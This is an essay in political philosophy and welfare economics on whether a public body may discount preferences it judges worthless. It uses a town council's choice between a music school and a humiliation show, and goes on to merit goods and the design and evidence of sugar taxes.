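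1. People can think and act for reasons. Respecting them means using political power only on principles that are as justifiable to them as to those who hold the power.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
3. A principle that depends on a disputed view of the good is not justifiable in this way to people who reasonably reject that view.
4. Discounting a preference as worthless depends on a disputed view of the good.
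5. A public body that discounts preferences as worthless therefore fails to respect the people who hold them.

Larmore linked respect to justification. Rawls explained that even careful people continue to disagree because evidence is complex, values conflict and people's experience differs. He called such difficulties the "burdens of judgment". He concluded that political power is legitimate only when citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse the principles behind it.

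Philosophers disagree about how far the argument reaches. According to Mang's *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (2013), Rawls confined neutrality to constitutional matters and basic justice, so it might not apply to a single grant. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong defends a wider version, covering every exercise of political power, in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall. He thinks the state exists to secure just conditions, so everything it does needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept.

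### Respecting a person who is wrong

Perfectionists reply that neutralists confuse respect for persons with respect for their opinions. People can revise their views in response to evidence and argument. If the council tells viewers why it thinks the show worthless, it treats them as able to follow and answer its reasons. On this account, the council must respect each viewer's capacity to reason but need not defer to the viewer's conclusion. It must also publish and defend its weights, because viewers cannot answer a discount hidden in a formula.

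Nussbaum (2017), in *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)*, agrees that respect is for persons, not their doctrines. But her objection to governments that denigrate people's central doctrines still applies, because such doctrines are part of a person's identity.

This answer protects only some preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes commitments that make up a person's sense of who she is from peripheral ones, and most viewers' taste for the show is surely peripheral. A woman who has run the show's fan club for twenty years may be an exception, but a worth filter gives all sixty viewers the same weight, so it would discount her preference too. Nussbaum's point therefore gives the council a reason not to apply its filter to things people often build their lives around, but no reason to count every taste in full.

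Neutralists also need to decide how reasonable a view must be to deserve this protection. A demanding standard requires that the view's adherents would still hold it as they learned more and reflected critically. A moderate standard requires them to be consistent and to respond to the evidence they come across. Nussbaum requires only that the view result from a person's effort to find meaning or value in life, so a belief in astrology may qualify.

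Wall sees a dilemma here. The stricter epistemic standards fit the idea that people deserve respect because they can respond to reasons, but they let the state disfavour astrology. Nussbaum's standard protects almost everyone, but it is hard to see why respect for people's reasoning should extend to views they reached with so little of it. In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014), Wall discusses Nussbaum's objection that political liberals who include epistemic standards have trouble distinguishing their idea of respect from a perfectionist's. Wall accepts the standards anyway and defends Rawls and Larmore for including them.

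Nussbaum could say that people deserve respect because they search for meaning, whether or not they reason well. This position seems coherent, but it replaces the argument's first premise. It also gives little reason to respect viewers who watch the show because it makes them laugh and are not searching for anything.

### Gaus on justifying coercion

Gaus argues from the premise that unjustified coercion is wrong to a much stricter rule. As Mang reconstructs his argument, people are morally free because nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral authority, and equal because everyone takes part in morality on the same footing. A moral claim on a person therefore needs a justification that she can validate from her own point of view.

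Gaus derives two requirements from this. Officials may not justify coercion in a way that favours some reasonable citizens' standards of value over others', and each rational and reflective citizen must have a conclusive reason to accept the policy. A shared value is not enough. Almost everyone values health, but people disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the illness, so Gaus thinks anti-smoking policies are unjustified. The same reasoning applies to subsidies, because coercive taxes pay for them.

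In the town, everyone might agree that music and amusement are both good but rank them differently. Gaus's argument would then rule out discounting the show. But it would also rule out paying for the show on the ground that it wins the unweighted sum by 120 to 100, because the forty residents who gain nothing from it have no conclusive reason to contribute. The council would probably have to leave the money with the taxpayers. Gaus's argument is therefore a poor defence of counting preferences equally, because it is an objection to taxing people on the basis of either total.

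Fowler and Stemplowska (2014), in *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, report that Gaus accepted much of this consequence. He classed healthcare and education as policies a state could do without, and he thought that many such policies would fail his test. They also report Quong's objection that people agree about justice only in the abstract, for example that everyone should have a fair share, and that no principle precise enough to guide action is everyone's first choice. Mang suggests that Gaus's later work may allow more, such as a policy that people choose by a fair procedure from a set of acceptable ones.

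### Mang's moderate perfectionism

Mang answers Gaus with judgements such as "hard-drug addiction is harmful to most, if not all, people". This claim is about what is bad for people, not what they believe, and it allows for exceptions such as the rare novelist who writes better on drugs. Mang thinks such claims are beyond reasonable doubt and do not depend on a general theory of the good life.

They also let the state avoid ranking values. It can promote friendship ahead of solitude because friendship matters to more citizens, while granting that solitude is better for some hermits. A hermit who gets nothing from that policy may still benefit from public support for art or knowledge, much as a student pays college fees that fund some services he will never use. Mang adds that taxing the hermit is only indirectly coercive. It takes a little of his money, whereas a compulsory three-year art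 course, with prison for anyone who refused, would interfere with how he lives.

This is a fairly good reply to the charge that perfectionists favour one group's standards, but a weaker reply to the demand for conclusive reasons. Mang argues that every citizen ought to care about public welfare, which gives the hermit a reason to pay, but the hermit could accept that reason and still care more about keeping his money. Mang would do better to reject Gaus's requirement outright, for the reason Quong gives.

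In the town example, a judgement about "most, if not all" viewers supports discounting their preferences but not excluding them. Suppose the show is worthless for fifty of the sixty viewers and fully worthwhile for the other ten. Its total should be 20. The council cannot tell who the ten are, but it can reach the same figure by giving all sixty a weight of one sixth, so it need not ignore the exceptions. However, it would need evidence that the show is worthless for so many people, which would be much harder to find than evidence of the damage hard drugs do.

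### Disagreement about justice

People disagree about questions of justice, such as abortion and taxation, as well as about the good life. If reasonable disagreement prevents a state from acting on a view of the good, it seems it should also prevent it from acting on a view of justice. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection because most neutralists allow the state to act on disputed views of justice but not on disputed views of the good.

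Quong replies that the two kinds of dispute usually differ. He calls a disagreement "justificatory" if the participants share premises by which they can assess each other's claims, and "foundational" if they do not. In one example, Tony and Sara disagree about whether a government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony puts religious freedom first and Sara puts equal opportunity first, but each accepts that the other has offered the right kind of reason. In another, Mike and Sara have no shared standard for deciding whether recreational drug use is wrong, because Mike appeals to God's word, while Sara is an atheist who thinks that drug use cannot be wrong if it harms nobody else.

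Quong defines reasonable people as those who accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. Their disputes about justice are justificatory by definition, whereas their disputes about the good life can extend to their most basic premises. He concludes that a reasonable person who loses a vote about justice can be expected to accept the result, but that a fair vote is not enough to legitimise a policy based on a disputed view of the good. The residents therefore could not make a worth filter legitimate just by voting on the weights.

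Fowler and Stemplowska ask which values people have to share. If a general commitment to freedom, equality and fairness is enough, a person may be outvoted by people whose argument depends on a further value she rejects, and it is unclear why she should accept the result. If people must share every value that anyone relies on, many ordinary disputes about justice count as foundational.

Quong could require only that people give the relevant values a plausible weight. But most people on both sides of the abortion debate probably see some value in both a woman's control over her body and the life of the foetus, and they disagree about how much weight to give each. Fowler and Stemplowska argue that losing a vote over weights can therefore be just as hard to accept as losing one over values. This matters for a worth filter because w is a weight. If a government may impose a disputed but plausible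 weighting of liberty against equality, neutralists need a further reason why it may not impose such a weighting of music against televised humiliation.

Some judgements about the good may not be open to reasonable dispute. The philosopher Joseph Chan compares John, who is wise and musical and has a good family and close friends, with Mark, a drug addict who gives up everything else for his habit. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John's life is more worthwhile. Quong answers that people might agree for unrelated reasons. A utilitarian might agree because John has more pleasure, and a Muslim because the Quran prohibits drugs. Fowler and Stemplowska point out that people accept liberal principles for equally varied reasons, and political liberals do not object to that.

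Their reply seems right about cases as extreme as Mark's. But it does not help the council much, since a reasonable person could easily think that watching the humiliation show for an hour a week does no harm to an otherwise full life.

*A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further, arguing that people can reasonably disagree about reciprocity, the commitment on which the liberal test of legitimacy rests. Quong can reply that he is working out which policies are legitimate among people who accept basic liberal ideas, not trying to persuade those who reject them. But Billingham argues in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that perfectionists can do the same and address their justifications to a different group. Tahzib did something similar when he classed people as unreasonable if they reject artistic excellence. If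 either side can choose its audience this way, it needs a separate argument that its audience is the right one.

### Ranking pursuits and self-respect

Rawls gave another reason for the state not to rank people's pursuits. He counted the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. He defined self-respect as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to do so. If the council announces that a pastime is worthless, people who have built their lives around it may lose that conviction. Rawls therefore thought self-respect in a just society depends on "democracy in judging one another's aims".

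Wall replies that the relevant good may be merited self-respect. A man who takes pride in a wasted life has the conviction Rawls describes but lacks merited self-respect, and a society that favours worthwhile pursuits may help him acquire it. This reply is more convincing when the council offers the man something better to do. If it only tells him that what he enjoys is worthless, he may lose the confidence he needs to try anything else.

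The council could spare the viewers this by keeping its weights secret. But secrecy would violate the perfectionists' own standard of respect, which requires the state to give citizens its reasons. The council might do better to praise the school in public and leave the show's weight at 1, although some viewers would still notice that it hadn't praised the show.

### Preferences that neutralists discount

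Neutralists do not give every preference full weight. Rawls discounts unjust desires, and Dworkin discounts external preferences. Quong told Marshall that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He does not conclude that the state should stop them, because he distrusts official power over the speech of minorities. He does not think that people who reject liberal ideas lose their other rights, but he denies that anyone has to justify the laws to them.

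Rawls and Quong object to such preferences because of what they imply for other people's claims, not because their objects lack worth. So neither would have a reason to discount the grass-counter's preference, or that of viewers who just like the show's jokes. A neutral council could discount only the preference of viewers who enjoy the show because they think the contestants are beneath them.

Many neutralists also let the state promote goods that all reasonable people accept, though few goods are likely to qualify, according to Bleeding Heart Libertarians. A council could try to defend the music school by arguing that it gives children skills and confidence useful in almost any way of life. If these benefits are worth more than 20 units beyond what the forty supporters already gain, the school would win with every weight at 1.

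## The anti-paternalist objection

Even a viewer who has never heard of neutrality might object that how she spends her evenings is none of the council's business. She could mean that the council insults her by trying to improve her life, that nobody can improve it against her convictions, or that officials will make mistakes or abuse their power. These complaints need separate answers, because we can't tell whether a policy will work from whether it is insulting.

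### Is a discount an insult?

*Liberalism without Perfection* (Quong, 2011) defines paternalism by its motive: one person tries to improve another's life because they doubt the other's ability to manage it well, even with the relevant information. This doesn't require coercion. A council that explains to viewers how a show's producers deceive the contestants is only providing information. But it acts paternalistically if it offers viewers cheap concert tickets because it thinks they will otherwise waste their evenings.

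Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because it denies people's standing as free and equal citizens, though large enough benefits can justify it. He and Wall disagree about a man who sees no point in visiting a natural park. Wall argued that if a friend would not invade the man's autonomy by offering him $50 to go, the state can subsidise his visit. Quong replied that the friend knows this particular man, whereas the state treats all its citizens as if they could not appreciate the park without a financial incentive.

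The comparison could easily support the opposite conclusion. The friend's offer reveals a low opinion of this man's taste, whereas a subsidy isn't a judgment of anyone in particular. A worth filter is also impersonal, since the council sets one weight for the humiliation show without examining any of the sixty viewers.

Perfectionists also deny that it is insulting to presume that people make mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their case, a state that enforces a sound but disputed view of justice presumes that those who reject that view are wrong, but not that they lack the capacities that make them equals. The same should hold when a state acts on a sound view of the good. A councillor who votes for a seat-belt law may know that she often forgets her own belt. People differ in how well they choose, but nobody thinks poor choosers have lower moral standing.

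This seems a good answer about moral standing, but people's social standing is easier to damage. If the council calls the show worthless, officials may look down on its viewers, and so may neighbours, especially in a town already divided by class. The council can reduce this harm by explaining its decision carefully, so discounting preferences risks insulting people but need not insult them.

Volberg (2015) argues in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's account makes impossible demands if people also have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. People constantly judge each other's abilities and act on those judgements, so there would be a lot of wrongness to reduce. Quong could reply that a duty not to insult others does not require anyone to minimise the number of insults.

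Quong's definition of paternalism covers a worth filter only if the council lowers the show's weight to get viewers to spend their evenings better, not if it just wants its grant to do more good or wants to support great art for its own sake. A council could test its motive by asking whether it would mind if the viewers kept watching the show at their own expense.

Dworkin raised a broader objection in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He accepted that other people's examples and ideas inevitably influence how anyone lives, but claimed a right to "ethical independence", which requires these influences to come from millions of free individual choices and not from majority decisions. Perfectionists reply that people have a right to make the important decisions that shape their lives, but that this right doesn't rule out all government efforts to promote the good. Dworkin's objection also does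 little to support the unweighted sum. If the council funds the show because it wins by 120 to 100, a majority is still using public money to shape what everyone in the town grows up with.

### Feinberg's sovereign right

In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated autonomy as a right of sovereignty over one's own life. He compared it to a nation's authority over its territory, which a foreign army violates even if its incursion is brief and beneficial. Raz weighed gains in autonomy against losses, but Feinberg thought others may not infringe a competent adult's autonomy even when doing so would be best for that person. He did allow others to stop a dangerous choice that was not voluntary enough to count as the person's own.

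Feinberg's view protects trivial choices as well as important ones, so the grass-counter doesn't have to show that counting grass is worthwhile. It would rule out a by-law that fined him even a small amount for his own good. But just as a nation's sovereignty gives it no claim on its neighbour's budget, a person's sovereignty gives her no claim on the town's grant, so the council can refuse to pay for the show without violating her sovereignty.

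Some contemporary Kantians would restrict the council more. Wall reports that they allow state action, coercive or not, only if it is necessary to make people independent of one another. A humiliation show would fail this test, but so would most music schools.

### Must people endorse what is good for them?

The endorsement constraint holds that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. If so, a council cannot help people by pushing them into activities they see no value in. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) quotes the political philosopher Will Kymlicka's conclusion that a policy which tries to "bypass or override people's beliefs about values" is self-defeating. Dworkin likewise held that a feature of someone's life cannot make it better for them if they think that feature has no value.

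Hurka distinguished a strong version of the constraint, on which an activity has no value without endorsement, from a weak one, on which endorsement only adds value. Suppose a woman endorses playing solitaire, which is worth 3 to her, but not playing the violin. On the weak version, playing the violin might be worth 10 to her with her endorsement and 4 without it, so a policy that moved her from solitaire to the violin would improve her life by 1 even if she did not endorse the change. On the strong version, playing the violin without endorsing it is worth 0, so the policy would make her life worse by 3. Hurka argued that only the strong version supports neutrality, and that the strong version is absurd.

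Sládeček cites as examples Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with works that others consider masterpieces. These cases show that a work can be good without its creator's approval, but not that making it made the creator's life better for him. A clearer counterexample might be a man who thinks friendship is overrated but is still better off for having friends.

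The constraint is most convincing when applied to worship, since a person who recites prayers without seeing any value in them seems to gain very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall objects that defenders of the constraint generalise too far from such cases. Whether an activity meets the constraint also depends on what endorsement involves. Suppose a government gives a tax break to people who visit art museums, and some who have no opinion about art start going. The visits add nothing to their lives if endorsement means positively affirming the value of art, but they may benefit if it means only not feeling alienated from the activity.

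The stricter reading would also undermine the case for the humiliation show. Some viewers watch it because it makes them laugh and would agree that it is worthless. Since they do not affirm its value, on this reading the show does not improve their lives either. On the looser reading, they may benefit from the show, but the museum visitors may also benefit from the museum. The constraint therefore gives the council no general reason to prefer what people already do over what the council might encourage them to try.

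People's convictions also change. A violinist might value her career for twenty years and then decide it was a waste, or despise it and later come to treasure it. The constraint does not settle which of her opinions counts. Wilkinson (2003) argues that no interpretation of it gives sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. He also argues that, for some important mistakes, the constraint is either implausible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted.

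In a related criticism, *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues that Dworkin concentrated on profound ethical convictions, although people hold many of their convictions without much reflection and the law helps to shape them. Most viewers' taste for the show is probably just as unreflective, and it may owe something to what the town's channel has broadcast for years. A deeply religious person's refusal to worship differently is much better evidence that a change would not benefit her.

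### Life as a challenge

Dworkin supported the constraint with what he called the challenge model of the good life, on which the goodness of a life lies in "the inherent value of a skilled performance of living". A person lives well by responding well to her circumstances. Dworkin denied that others could improve the challenge by removing bad options in advance, because she would then have less to judge for herself. His argument extends the constraint to policies that don't force anyone to do anything.

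But a person's circumstances always include other people's decisions. A town that pays for the show shapes its residents' choices as much as one that pays for the school. If the show stays legal but unsubsidised, a viewer still has to decide whether to watch it, and perhaps whether it is worth paying for. It is hard to see why she would respond less skilfully to an unsubsidised temptation than to a subsidised one. The model also gives too little weight to what a person achieves, if someone can respond skilfully to her circumstances and still spend her life counting grass.

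Hurka replied to the constraint by considering outright bans. If the state forbids only the worst of ten activities, a person can still choose any of the other nine according to her own values. She may endorse the one she chooses, so the constraint does not show that the ban has failed. Hurka also argued that nobody loses anything of value when the state forbids an activity with a value of zero, even if the ban leads to nothing better.

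Sládeček objects that the person loses the pleasure. Enjoyment is a plausible good, and a theory that leaves it out makes the remaining goods look cold. So losing the show would deprive its viewers of something good even if it were otherwise worthless, as would fencing off the town's lawns for the grass-counter.

A more serious difficulty is that the state has to identify the worst option correctly. Hurka's example was the reasoning of people who would ban homosexuality because they consider it evil, not just less valuable than heterosexuality. Sládeček replies that this is the view of a particular group, often held on religious grounds, and not an objective reason that could justify a law. The case is a warning about Hurka's argument because the number of options left after a mistaken ban doesn't measure what people lose. Such a law forces nobody into a heterosexual relationship, but it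 shuts people out of some of the most valuable relationships they could have.

Hurka also thought pressure could give people better motives. In one of his examples, a philosopher knows he should be reading philosophy but cannot resist the television until his wife makes him read. He may later be grateful. Sládeček allows that a wife may switch off the set, but says he would feel differently if the police came to do it. People let those close to them interfere in ways they would not accept from officials, and families do not need the kind of legitimacy a state does.

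### Official error and abuse

Perfectionists reply that distrust of officials in general, as opposed to distrust of a particular government, would equally undermine the enforcement of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Simon Caney for this reply. But filtering preferences by their worth also gives more specific reasons for distrust, which the reply does not address.

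For one thing, any weight below about 0.83 moves the grant to the school, so an official whose sister runs the school only has to persuade others that the show deserves a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Outsiders would find it very hard to show that the lower figure was dishonest. The legal rights that Sher relies on to prevent abuses would not help either, because they protect people from persecution and nobody has a right to a grant.

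A filter can also make its own errors harder to notice. If officials misjudge what residents value, an unweighted sum will include strong preferences that conflict with their judgment. Officials who use a filter have already discounted some of those preferences, and they may dismiss the viewers' complaints as more evidence of poor taste. The council can limit this danger by discounting only the preference for the show and counting the viewers' opinions about the filter in full.

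Courts and tax authorities make mistakes too, but people can usually appeal against them on the basis of evidence and published rules. A council could imitate this by fixing its weights before it knows which projects will compete, allowing only a few values, such as 1, 0.5 and 0, and giving every discount an expiry date. These rules would make favouritism harder but do less to correct honest mistakes, because an appeal panel may share the officials' tastes.

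### Expanding opportunity instead of correcting preferences

The economist Robert Sugden argues that public bodies should not try to correct preferences at all. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he mainly criticises behavioural economists who try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. A cafeteria customer may take cake when cake is at the front, and fruit when fruit is there. Sugden sees no reason to assume that the customer has a consistent true preference beneath these choices that an expert could recover.

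Sugden therefore judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, not by how well they satisfy a corrected set of preferences. A person has an interest in being able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her wants change or conflict. He also addresses his recommendations to individuals looking for mutually beneficial agreements, rather than to a planner who surveys everyone's welfare.

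This objection applies to Harsanyi's correction for error as well as to a worth filter. If the town followed Sugden, it would ask how residents could get more of what they might want at a price they would accept. The producers could sell tickets to the show and parents could pay for music lessons, without either group having to defend its tastes to the other.

Sugden's approach works less well for a single public grant, because each project would expand some people's opportunities but not others'. Leaving both projects to the market avoids choosing between them, but children whose parents cannot pay would have no lessons. The council could pay for their lessons to widen their opportunities, but if it then has to decide which opportunities are worth paying for, it needs a standard. Raz would say that opportunities to do worthless things should not count. Sugden can reject that standard, but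 he would have to rely on something like people's willingness to pay, which gives the rich more influence.

Perfectionists and defenders of opportunity can support the same policy. Sládeček describes a town where nobody yet jogs and a health committee proposes running paths. The paths add an option without removing any, and residents may come to value running once they can try it.

### When the council only withholds help

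A filter that affects only grants avoids many of these objections. Wall suggests imagining that a subsidy comes from a voluntary state lottery, so that nobody pays for it under threat. If the council spent lottery money on the school, it would not coerce the viewers or the taxpayers. The viewers would have no complaint based on Feinberg's right or the endorsement constraint.

Part of the insult would remain. Quong told Marshall that liberal institutions should give people a fair framework for pursuing their own plans, not promote a particular way of life. Refusing a grant because of the show's worth departs from that ideal even if nobody is worse off than before.

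Sládeček thinks refusals of this kind can be respectful. A resident who prefers watching reality television on his sofa cannot reasonably complain of discrimination when the council pays for running paths, because the council has not denied his ability to plan his own life. Many people also accept public spending on things they never use, and may be glad that the state preserves historic buildings they have no intention of visiting. But running paths have an obvious health benefit that people with very different tastes can recognise, so a council would find it harder to justify favouring music over comedy. Sládeček also thinks the state exceeds its competence if it officially declares a worthless activity to be morally void and degrading. On this view, the council could give reasons for funding the school but could not officially condemn the show's fans.

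The worry about error and favouritism applies almost as strongly to refused grants as to bans. A refused grant is less dramatic, so fewer people will investigate the reasons for it, and a biased official can repeat it year after year. The harm is usually smaller, because the viewers can look for other funding. But if the council owns the only hall and the only transmitter in town, withholding help would in practice close the show.

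## Merit goods, arts subsidies and sin taxes

Most governments already pay for things that they think people undervalue, and tax things that they think people consume too much of. The economist Richard Musgrave named the first practice in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959). A merit good is one that a government supplies or subsidises beyond what people would choose to pay for, because it judges the good valuable. *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2016) gives school lunches, healthcare and housing for the poor as Musgrave's examples. The usual economic argument for public provision is that nobody can exclude people who don't pay. That argument doesn't explain why the state should provide school lunches, because a school could easily turn away a child who hadn't paid.

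Merit goods conflict with what economists call consumer sovereignty. Desmarais-Tremblay divides this idea into an assumption, that people know what is good for them, and a principle, that all individual preferences and nothing else should count towards social welfare. Some defenders of merit goods reject only the assumption, pointing out that people can be ignorant, impatient or swayed by advertising. Others reject the principle, as a council does when it discounts the preference for the humiliation show because it judges that preference to have little worth.

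Musgrave's own view is harder to classify. In *Merit Goods* (2018), a dictionary entry he first wrote in 1987, he said the term had no agreed application and was best applied where community values restrain individual choice. His examples include historic sites, national holidays, learning and the arts, which people may support out of concern for their community even when their own preferences differ.

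Many economists rejected the concept. James Buchanan thought it unacceptable for a government to impose goods on people. Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, called merit wants "a normatively empty box". He argued that they were redundant where effects on third parties could explain the policy, and otherwise had no place in a theory based on individual preferences. A perfectionist can agree that merit wants have no place in such a theory and conclude that the theory is incomplete.

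### Adding £5 to a concert visit

Economists write merit into a welfare function by adding to each unit consumed a value that consumers do not assign to it. Suppose a concert visit costs £20 to provide, and officials value it at £5 more than the audience does. If v is what a visit is worth to the person making it, and m is the officials' extra £5, another visit is worthwhile as long as

v + m ≥ cost

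which means as long as v is at least £15. People buy tickets when v is at least the price, so officials should set the price at £15 and pay the remaining £5. In this simple case the subsidy equals the extra value. The result assumes that raising the money does no damage elsewhere and that officials have no wish to redistribute income through ticket prices.

Adding m is different from multiplying by the weight w. If m is £5, officials add £5 to the value of a visit whether the visitor would pay £16 or £60. A weight of 1.25 would add £4 in the first case and £15 in the second. Adding m also gives £5 of value to the visit of a bored schoolboy who would pay nothing, so officials who do this are no longer just weighting what people want.

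In *Operational expressions for the marginal cost of indirect taxation when merit arguments matter* (Schroyen, 2009), the extra value a government places on a good can change with the quantity consumed. A government might tolerate a little red wine and count only further glasses as harmful. It might value a regular dental check more than patients do, and leave any further treatment to their judgement. A council could add £5 to the value of a resident's first two concerts each year and nothing to the third.

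The economist Timothy Besley modelled merit by multiplying the quantity instead, so that officials treat each visit to the dentist as if it were, for example, two. Schroyen, in *An alternative way to model merit good arguments*, objected that this leads to taxes on merit goods whenever demand responds weakly to price. Suppose a family makes ten visits, and a 1 per cent fall in price raises its demand by only 0.5 per cent. If each visit counts as two, dental care is half as expensive as the family thinks, and it should want about 14 visits' worth. Seven real visits would provide that, so officials would have to tax dental care to discourage the other three. Adding a value to each visit avoids this odd result.

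Kanbur, Pirttilae and Tuomala (2004), in *Non-Welfarist Optimal Taxation and Behavioral Public Economics*, treat merit goods and modern sin taxes as cases of one model, in which people act on one set of preferences and the government evaluates the results by another. In one of their examples, a "puritanical" government wants people to work harder than they would like, so it subsidises the last pound the highest earner makes. The mathematics is the same whether the preferences the government uses are ones people wish they had or ones only officials hold, so the formula alone can't show whether a policy is perfectionist.

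### Taxing the harm people overlook

A sin tax is a tax on something, such as tobacco or alcohol, that is thought to harm the buyer and perhaps others. The modern economic case for it starts from people's own mistakes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, imagine someone deciding each week whether to buy a bag of potato chips. She should buy it if the immediate pleasure, v, is greater than the later harm to her health, c, plus the price, p. But in the shop she multiplies the later harm by a factor β, which is below 1 if she has a kind of impatience that she disapproves of at every other moment.

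Suppose the price and the health cost are £1 each, v is £1.90 and β is 0.9. She buys the chips because £1.90 is more than 0.9 × £2 = £1.80, although she would have decided against it the week before. A tax of 22p raises the costs she feels in the shop to about £2, so she doesn't buy the chips. She would still buy them in a week when she expected £2.10 of pleasure, and by her own long-run standard she should.

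A single tax on foods such as potato chips cannot suit everyone, since some shoppers have no trouble controlling themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that a small tax does these people little harm, because they give up only purchases they were nearly indifferent about. O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest selling licences that exempt the holder from the tax in future. People choose more patiently for next month than for this minute, so if they knew exactly how much they would enjoy the chips, only those who ought to eat them would buy a licence, even at one cent.

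When people differ, the optimal tax is the average unnoticed harm, weighted by how much each group's purchases respond to the tax:

t = Σ(bᵢ·rᵢ) / Σrᵢ

Here bᵢ is the harm per can that group i overlooks, and rᵢ is the number of cans the group gives up. Suppose group A overlooks 30p of harm per can and gives up two cans, while group B overlooks none and gives up one. The tax is (30 × 2 + 0 × 1) / 3 = 20p. If officials raised it slightly above 20p, each further can that A gave up would bring a gain of 10p, and each further can that B gave up would bring a loss of 20p. A would give up twice as many cans as B, so the gains and losses would cancel out.

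The tax is higher than 15p, the simple average of 30p and 0p, because the people who make the larger mistake also respond more to it. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, show that under mild conditions the best tax exceeds the average distortion caused by poor self-control, although voters will usually choose a lower tax.

This tax requires no judgement of worth. The drinker's pleasure counts in full, however trivial it is, and the tax falls to zero if she knows the harm and accepts it. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, stress that a health risk is not in itself a reason for a tax, because a person can rationally decide that a drink is worth the risk. By this reasoning, the grass-counter would owe no tax for using the lawns, and the viewers of the humiliation show would owe tax only if they watched more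 than they themselves thought wise.

The tax does require a different judgement, about which of a person's preferences to follow. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about whether policymakers should respect people's long-run or short-run preferences. There is usually a good case for following the long-run preference, because the person holds it most of the time and has to live with the results. But people can make plans that are too strict, and someone who resolves never to eat cake may be right to eat it at her daughter's wedding. An official who always follows the long-run preference could end up enforcing temperance while claiming to respect people's preferences.

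The estimated tax also depends heavily on the size of the mistake. *Obesity paternalism and the fat tax* reports a calibration by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which half the population is fully rational. The optimal tax on chips is 5 per cent if β for the other half is 0.99, 28 per cent if it is 0.95, and 63 per cent if it is 0.9. An official who disliked junk food could therefore justify the tax he wanted by assuming slightly less self-control.

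### What sugar taxes have achieved

By mid-2019, seven US cities and 39 countries taxed sugary drinks, and the most common rate in the US cities was one cent per ounce. Allcott and colleagues review trials in which children and adolescents who were given diet drinks in place of sugary ones for 12 to 18 months ended up two to four pounds lighter. The evidence that sugary drinks cause disease is weaker. Pooled studies link one more sugary drink a day to a 13 per cent higher risk of type 2 diabetes and a 17 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease, but people who drink more soda may differ in other ways that affect their health.

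Insurers and governments pay most American medical bills, so much of the cost falls on other people. Allcott and colleagues put that share at perhaps 0.8 to 0.9 cents per ounce, but caution that this may be too high, since some evidence suggests that obese employees with insurance through their jobs pay for their care through lower wages. If the figure is roughly right, it would justify most of a one-cent tax without appealing to people's mistakes.

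In *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), the same three economists combined shopping records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, and estimated an optimal US soda tax of 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. Surveys of this kind cannot fully separate mistakes from tastes. If people who know more about nutrition also like sweet drinks less, comparing them with everyone else will count part of that difference in taste as a mistake.

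The optimal tax for a single city could be as much as 60 per cent lower, because residents can shop elsewhere. Later evidence is more favourable to city taxes. Kaplan and colleagues (2024) compared five US cities that had taxed sugary drinks with weighted combinations of places that had not. Prices rose and purchases fell, each by about 33 per cent, and they found no offsetting rise in purchases across the border.

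The United Kingdom's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which began in April 2018, instead sets its rate by sugar content. Manufacturers at first paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24p a litre on those with at least 8 grams, or about 8p on an ordinary can at the higher rate. Many avoided the levy by using less sugar. Allcott and colleagues also favour taxing sugar instead of liquid, because the sugar causes the harm.

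Pell and colleagues (2021) studied the levy with weekly records from a panel of about 22,000 British households. They projected forward the trend from before the government announced the levy and compared it with purchases a year after the levy took effect, using toiletries as a control. Households bought about as much soft drink as expected, but the drinks contained roughly 30 grams less sugar per household each week, a fall of about 10 per cent. Rogers and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to the weights of English schoolchildren. They found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was about 8 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied, but found no such fall among boys or among children aged 4 and 5.

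The purchasing result is fairly strong, because the timing fits and manufacturers had a clear reason to change their recipes. The obesity result is less certain, since it is hard to see why the levy would help girls and not boys. Neither study measured how much harm people had overlooked, so neither can show that the rate is right. The levy also bears on the charge that sin taxes insult people, because much of its effect came from changes to the recipes, and drinkers had to do very little.

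### Who pays a sin tax?

Americans with household incomes below $25,000 a year get about 200 calories a day from sugary drinks, and those above $75,000 get about 117, so a tax on these drinks takes more from the poor. But Allcott and colleagues point out that people who pay more tax are not necessarily worse off. If poor consumers overlook more of the harm from these drinks, or cut back more when they are taxed, their health also benefits more.

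Suppose the 20p tax in the earlier example leads A, a poor household, to cut its purchases from ten cans a week to eight, and B, a richer one, to cut its purchases from five to four. A pays £1.60 in tax. It also avoids 60p of harm it had overlooked and gives up about 20p of enjoyment, a net benefit of about 40p before tax. B pays 80p and loses about 10p of enjoyment. If the government returns the £2.40 in equal shares of £1.20, A breaks even and B gains 30p. If it returns £1.40 to A and £1 to B, A gains 20p and B gains 10p. Without a refund, A would be £1.20 worse off. The tax can therefore help everyone, as O'Donoghue and Rabin claim is sometimes possible, but here only if the money goes back largely to the people who paid it.

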